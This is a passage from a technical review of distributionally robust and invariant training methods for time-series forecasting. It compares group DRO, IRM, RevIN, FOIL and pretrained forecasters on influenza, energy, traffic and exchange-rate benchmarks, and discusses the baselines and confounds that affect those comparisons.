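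Zhao and colleagues do not report group DRO combined with RevIN, so their results do not show whether worst-case training still helps after normalisation. The nearest substitute is IRM, which is designed to learn relations that hold in every group. Without RevIN, IRM reduced Crossformer's error by 39 per cent on influenza and 21 per cent on ETTh1. With RevIN, adding IRM changed the error from 0.815 to 0.809 on influenza and from 0.085 to 0.089 on ETTh1, and made forecasts slightly worse on exchange rates and slightly better on ETTh2. Most of IRM's benefit without RevIN therefore seems to have come from partly correcting for changes in level and spread. The same may be true of group DRO on influenza, but IRM has a different objective, so this is only a guess.

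Normalisation leaves room for improvement. ShifTS, which includes RevIN, had 18 per cent lower error than RevIN alone on influenza, 11 per cent lower on ETTh1, 5 per cent lower on ETTh2 and 1 per cent lower on exchange rates. It learns which patterns in related series consistently help to predict the target over time, forecasts those patterns, and uses them to forecast the target. Both parts of its objective are ordinary mean squared errors, with no worst-case step, so the extra accuracy comes from better use of the inputs.

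### Time segments as groups

These datasets have no group labels, so Zhao and colleagues cut the training period into equal-length segments and treated each segment as a group. Liu, Kamarthi and colleagues had earlier done the same in *Time-Series Forecasting for Out-of-Distribution Generalization Using Invariant Learning* (2024), tuning the number of segments between two and ten.

The experiment used Informer, an older neural forecaster, with a horizon of 96 steps (16 weeks for influenza). The table gives MSEs averaged over three runs. The column for other penalties covers three methods that each add a penalty to the average loss. One penalises differences in loss between segments, another penalises the size of the network's outputs, and the third penalises the amount of information in its internal representation.

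| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | Other penalties | ERM with RevIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 0.782 | 0.781 | 0.781 to 0.787 | 0.169 |
| Influenza | 3.974 | 3.721 | 3.671 to 3.674 | 1.350 |
| ETTh1 | 0.965 | 0.880 | 0.874 to 0.891 | 0.108 |
| ETTh2 | 3.070 | 3.192 | 3.209 to 3.246 | 0.236 |

Group DRO and the three penalties have very different objectives, yet their errors are within 2 per cent of one another on each dataset. Where they differ from ERM, they all differ in the same direction. This suggests a common cause other than the worst-case step, and tuning is a plausible one. Liu and colleagues took the ERM forecaster's settings from a public software library, but tuned the other four methods as DomainBed recommends. They tuned IRM the same way, and it did much better on ETTh1, with an error of 0.495, so the segments carry some useful information.

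The influenza result also depends on the error measure. Group DRO's MSE is 6 per cent lower than ERM's, but its MAE is higher, at 1.888 against 1.722. This would happen if robust training reduced a few very large errors and increased many moderate ones. The size of the difference is uncertain because the ERM figures match the paper's results for 12 weeks, not the stated 16. At 16 weeks, ERM had an MSE of 4.187 and an MAE of 1.773. If group DRO's figures are for 16 weeks, its MSE is 11 per cent lower and its MAE is still higher.

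On ETTh1, group DRO did better than ERM with Informer but worse with Crossformer. Neither paper reports the spread between runs for these comparisons, but both include results for Crossformer trained by ERM on the same series, which allows a rough check. Averaged over the four shared horizons, the two papers' ERM errors are almost equal on ETTh1 (0.256 and 0.254) but differ on ETTh2 (1.099 and 0.937) and exchange rates (1.294 and 0.819). On exchange rates, the difference between the two ERM results is more than 200 times the difference between ERM and group DRO in Zhao and colleagues' results. On ETTh2, the first difference is about three quarters of the second. RevIN's errors are well below both ERM results on all three series.

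Equal time segments may also help group DRO little, because the conditions that matter recur in many series. A segment of a year or more contains both summer and winter, so the average losses of such segments may be similar. Liu and colleagues' own method, FOIL, infers the groups during training. When they limited it to two groups on the influenza data, one contained mainly winters and the other mainly summers, and the 2009–10 swine flu pandemic contributed more to the winter group. These groups make more sense for influenza than consecutive blocks of time.

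However, better groups made only a modest difference to accuracy. FOIL had the lowest error on all four datasets, from 0.088 on ETTh1 to 1.047 on influenza. But FOIL includes RevIN, which alone achieved 90 to 99 per cent of FOIL's reduction in error from plain ERM. In Zhao and colleagues' later experiment with Crossformer, FOIL did better than RevIN on influenza and ETTh1, about equally well on ETTh2, and worse on exchange rates.

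### Electricity demand with calendar groups

WOODS, the benchmark by Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, includes a forecasting task that suits group DRO better. The data cover 13 years of half-hourly electricity demand in five Australian states. The forecaster, a small transformer, predicts the next day's demand from seven days of demand, 42 older demand values and five calendar features, such as the hour and the day of the year. There are 13 groups, one for each month and one for public holidays. All 13 occur in the training, validation and test data, so the task tests whether a forecaster does well on conditions that are rare but present in its training data.

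Gagnon-Audet and colleagues tried 20 random settings per method and repeated the search three times. Their main ERM baseline gives small groups extra weight, so it is a form of balanced sampling. They also trained a plain ERM model that ignores the groups. The table gives root mean squared errors for the models with the best average validation error, with reported uncertainty in brackets.

| Training | Average error | Worst-group error |
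|---|---|---|
| Plain ERM | 227.7 (2.6) | 409.8 (4.2) |
| ERM with extra weight on small groups | 232.0 (2.6) | 397.3 (8.5) |
| Group DRO | 237.1 (3.6) | 408.8 (2.4) |

Average error can serve as in-distribution error here because every group is in the training data. Group DRO's average error is 4 per cent higher than plain ERM's, and its worst-group error is almost the same. If the bracketed figures are independent standard errors, the difference in average error is about two standard errors. Group DRO also has higher errors than the reweighted ERM model on both measures, though by less than one and a half standard errors. The experiment therefore provides no sign of a benefit from worst-case training, and some evidence that it slightly increases average error.

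Selecting models by their worst-group performance raised the worst-group error of group DRO and of the reweighted ERM model, but lowered that of plain ERM to 396.0.

Part of the reason may be that the calendar features do not include a holiday indicator. A forecaster can learn from the day of the year that demand is unusual on Christmas Day, but Good Friday and Easter Monday fall on different dates each year. Giving more weight to past holidays does not supply the dates of future ones. If holidays are the worst group, adding the holiday calendar to the inputs would probably help more than any change to the objective.

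### Cases in which DRO wins

DRO clearly beats ERM in some recent experiments, but the reason for the win matters. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Online Learning* (2026) compares the two on a decision problem with simulated demand, where a demand index takes one of five values, in versions that either update with each observation or refit to all the data. After 10 observations, the updating version of DRO is on average 0.026 away from the best achievable score. After 10,000, the gap is about 0.000006. The gap for ERM does not close, however much data it receives.

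This experiment scores both methods on the robust objective itself. ERM minimises a different quantity, so it would not generally reach the robust optimum, but it would eventually have the lower average loss under the original distribution. The result confirms that the DRO algorithm solves the robust problem, but does not show that its solution is more useful after a real shift. DRO was also slower. For 10,000 observations, its updating version took 0.0225 seconds, compared with 0.0037 for ERM. When both methods refitted to all the data, DRO took about 76 times as long.

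On real energy data, the largest improvement from distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is in Wen and Yang's four-region carbon study, but additional training and synthetic data may account for much of the difference.

Researchers have also applied methods related to DRO to traffic and other sensor networks. *RiskTraf* (2026) applies risk extrapolation to traffic flow. Unlike group DRO, risk extrapolation allows limited negative group weights, so its uncertainty set includes conditions somewhat beyond those in the training data. For example, if two groups have losses of 1 and 2, the worst mixture under group DRO has a loss of 2, while risk extrapolation with weights of −0.5 and 1.5 gives a loss of 2.5.

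The usual implementation replaces this worst case with a penalty on the variance of the group losses. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, this version did no better overall than group DRO. Its MSE was the same on influenza and exchange rates, higher on ETTh1 (0.314 against 0.278) and slightly lower on ETTh2 (1.142 against 1.150). The experiment used time segments as groups, and a traffic forecaster with more meaningful groups could do better.

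*diffIRM* (2025) combines IRM with data from a diffusion model, so it would need a control for data augmentation. *Reversible Residual Normalization Alleviates Spatio-Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) extends reversible normalisation to data that differ between places as well as over time. For a robust traffic model, a standard forecaster with this normalisation may be a stronger baseline than one with RevIN.

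### Pretrained forecasters

The standard forecasters discussed so far each learned from a single dataset. Pretrained forecasters learn from a large collection of series from many fields, and can then forecast a new series without further training (zero-shot forecasting). They are still non-robust baselines, because pretraining generally minimises an average loss. But their training data are much more varied, so a pattern that is new in one electricity region may have appeared in the data from another field.

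Maji, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CarbonX*, tested five pretrained models on forecasting carbon intensity up to four days ahead. The table gives results for 13 electricity grids in the second half of 2021. Errors are mean absolute percentage errors, which divide each absolute error by the true value. The 90th percentile describes the forecasts with large errors. The last column gives the average error after fine-tuning (brief additional training) on each grid.

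| Forecaster | Type | Average error | 90th percentile | Average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnsembleCI | Trained for each grid | 7.75% | 17.57% | – |
| CarbonCast | Trained for each grid | 8.38% | 15.61% | – |
| Sundial | Pretrained | 9.59% | 16.54% | – |
| Time-MoE | Pretrained | 9.59% | 20.25% | 10.66% |
| Weighted moving average | Simple statistics | 11.49% | 24.72% | – |
| MOMENT | Pretrained | 13.63% | 29.18% | 10.23% |
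| TimesFM | Pretrained | 15.73% | 29.59% | 10.39% |
| Chronos | Pretrained | 15.87% | 29.98% | 16.32% |

Sundial and Time-MoE come close to the specialised models, which also use data on each grid's energy sources. The other three do worse than a moving average that gives recent values more weight. Size does not explain the ranking, since Chronos, one of those three, has 710 million parameters and Time-MoE has 50 million. Because a pretrained model is not automatically a strong baseline, a researcher has to test several alongside a simple method.

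Additional inputs still affect accuracy. CarbonCast uses weather forecasts and first predicts how much electricity each source will generate. Its average error on the German grid was 11.7 per cent, compared with 21.1 per cent for Sundial.

The 90th-percentile error reflects the purpose of robust training better than the average error does. Sundial and Time-MoE have the same average error, but Sundial's large errors are considerably smaller. CarbonCast has a higher average error than EnsembleCI but a lower 90th-percentile error. A DRO model that gave up some average accuracy to reduce large errors would have to be compared with choosing between models like these, which requires no worst-case training.

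Maji and colleagues also tested Sundial on 214 grids worldwide, using data from Electricity Maps, the source of Wen and Yang's data. The average error was 15.8 per cent overall, ranging from 3.9 per cent in Asia to 73.6 per cent in Oceania. Without the 11 grids in Oceania, it would have been 12.7 per cent. Percentage errors become very large when the true value is close to zero, so a few grids with very clean electricity can dominate the average.

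Fine-tuning reduced average error by about a quarter for MOMENT and a third for TimesFM, but it made Chronos and Time-MoE slightly worse. A pretrained model therefore has two standard baselines, the untuned model and the model after ordinary fine-tuning, and either can be better.

*TimeRFT* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning, which raises the probability that the model assigns to the true future values, with fine-tuning based on reinforcement learning. In the latter, the model generates eight forecasts for each window. Each part of a forecast receives a reward based on accuracy and on how well the forecast reproduces the fluctuations of the true series. Training makes the better forecasts more likely, and a penalty keeps the model close to its pretrained version.

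The TimeRFT experiments used MOIRAI-MoE, another pretrained forecaster, on eight datasets. The table gives the MSE on four of them after training on all the available data. Each dataset has its own scale, so errors are comparable only within a row. "Plain reinforcement" leaves out TimeRFT's special rewards and its selection of training windows.

| Dataset | Best model without pretraining | Pretrained, untuned | Ordinary fine-tuning | Plain reinforcement | TimeRFT |
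|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle traffic | 2.922 | 4.186 | 2.421 | 2.276 | 2.032 |
| Transformer temperature | 5.328 | 10.909 | 5.411 | 5.269 | 4.900 |
| Jena weather | 10.859 | 9.891 | 9.158 | 9.222 | 8.996 |
| European electricity load | 18.789 | 22.832 | 5.379 | 4.105 | 3.767 |

TimeRFT's MSE averaged about 10 per cent lower than that of ordinary fine-tuning across all datasets and amounts of training data. The standard baselines vary more than this. On electricity load, fine-tuning cut the pretrained model's error by three quarters. On transformer temperature, a network without pretraining did slightly better than the fine-tuned model. On Jena weather, fine-tuning with 20 per cent of the data raised the error from 9.891 to 10.253.

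Before training, TimeRFT, which is not a form of DRO, discards the windows that the pretrained model forecasts very well or very badly, whereas KL-DRO would give the very bad ones the most weight. Li and colleagues argue that the badly forecast windows are often corrupted or beyond the model's ability, and make training unstable. Faulty meter readings and unpredictable groups cause the same problem in DRO. TimeRFT's success does not show that discarding hard windows is better, because TimeRFT also changes the reward and the training method.

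Another test used related series that were not in the fine-tuning data. TimeRFT had 8 per cent less error than ordinary fine-tuning on a second set of Seattle traffic sensors, 3 per cent less on a second transformer station and 8 per cent less in a second electricity region. On the original series, with all the training data, the reductions were 16, 9 and 30 per cent. If TimeRFT's advantage came mainly from robustness, it should have been larger on the unfamiliar series. The comparison is rough, because the advantage on the original series also depends on the amount of training data. On the original electricity load series, the advantage was only 5 per cent when the models trained on a twentieth of the data.

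Neither *CarbonX* nor *TimeRFT* includes a DRO model, so their results don't show whether worst-case training would improve a pretrained forecaster. A test would have to compare the robust method with both the untuned model and ordinary fine-tuning, because a method could beat fine-tuning just by changing the model very little. On the 13 grids, for example, the untuned Time-MoE model beat its ordinarily fine-tuned version by about one percentage point.
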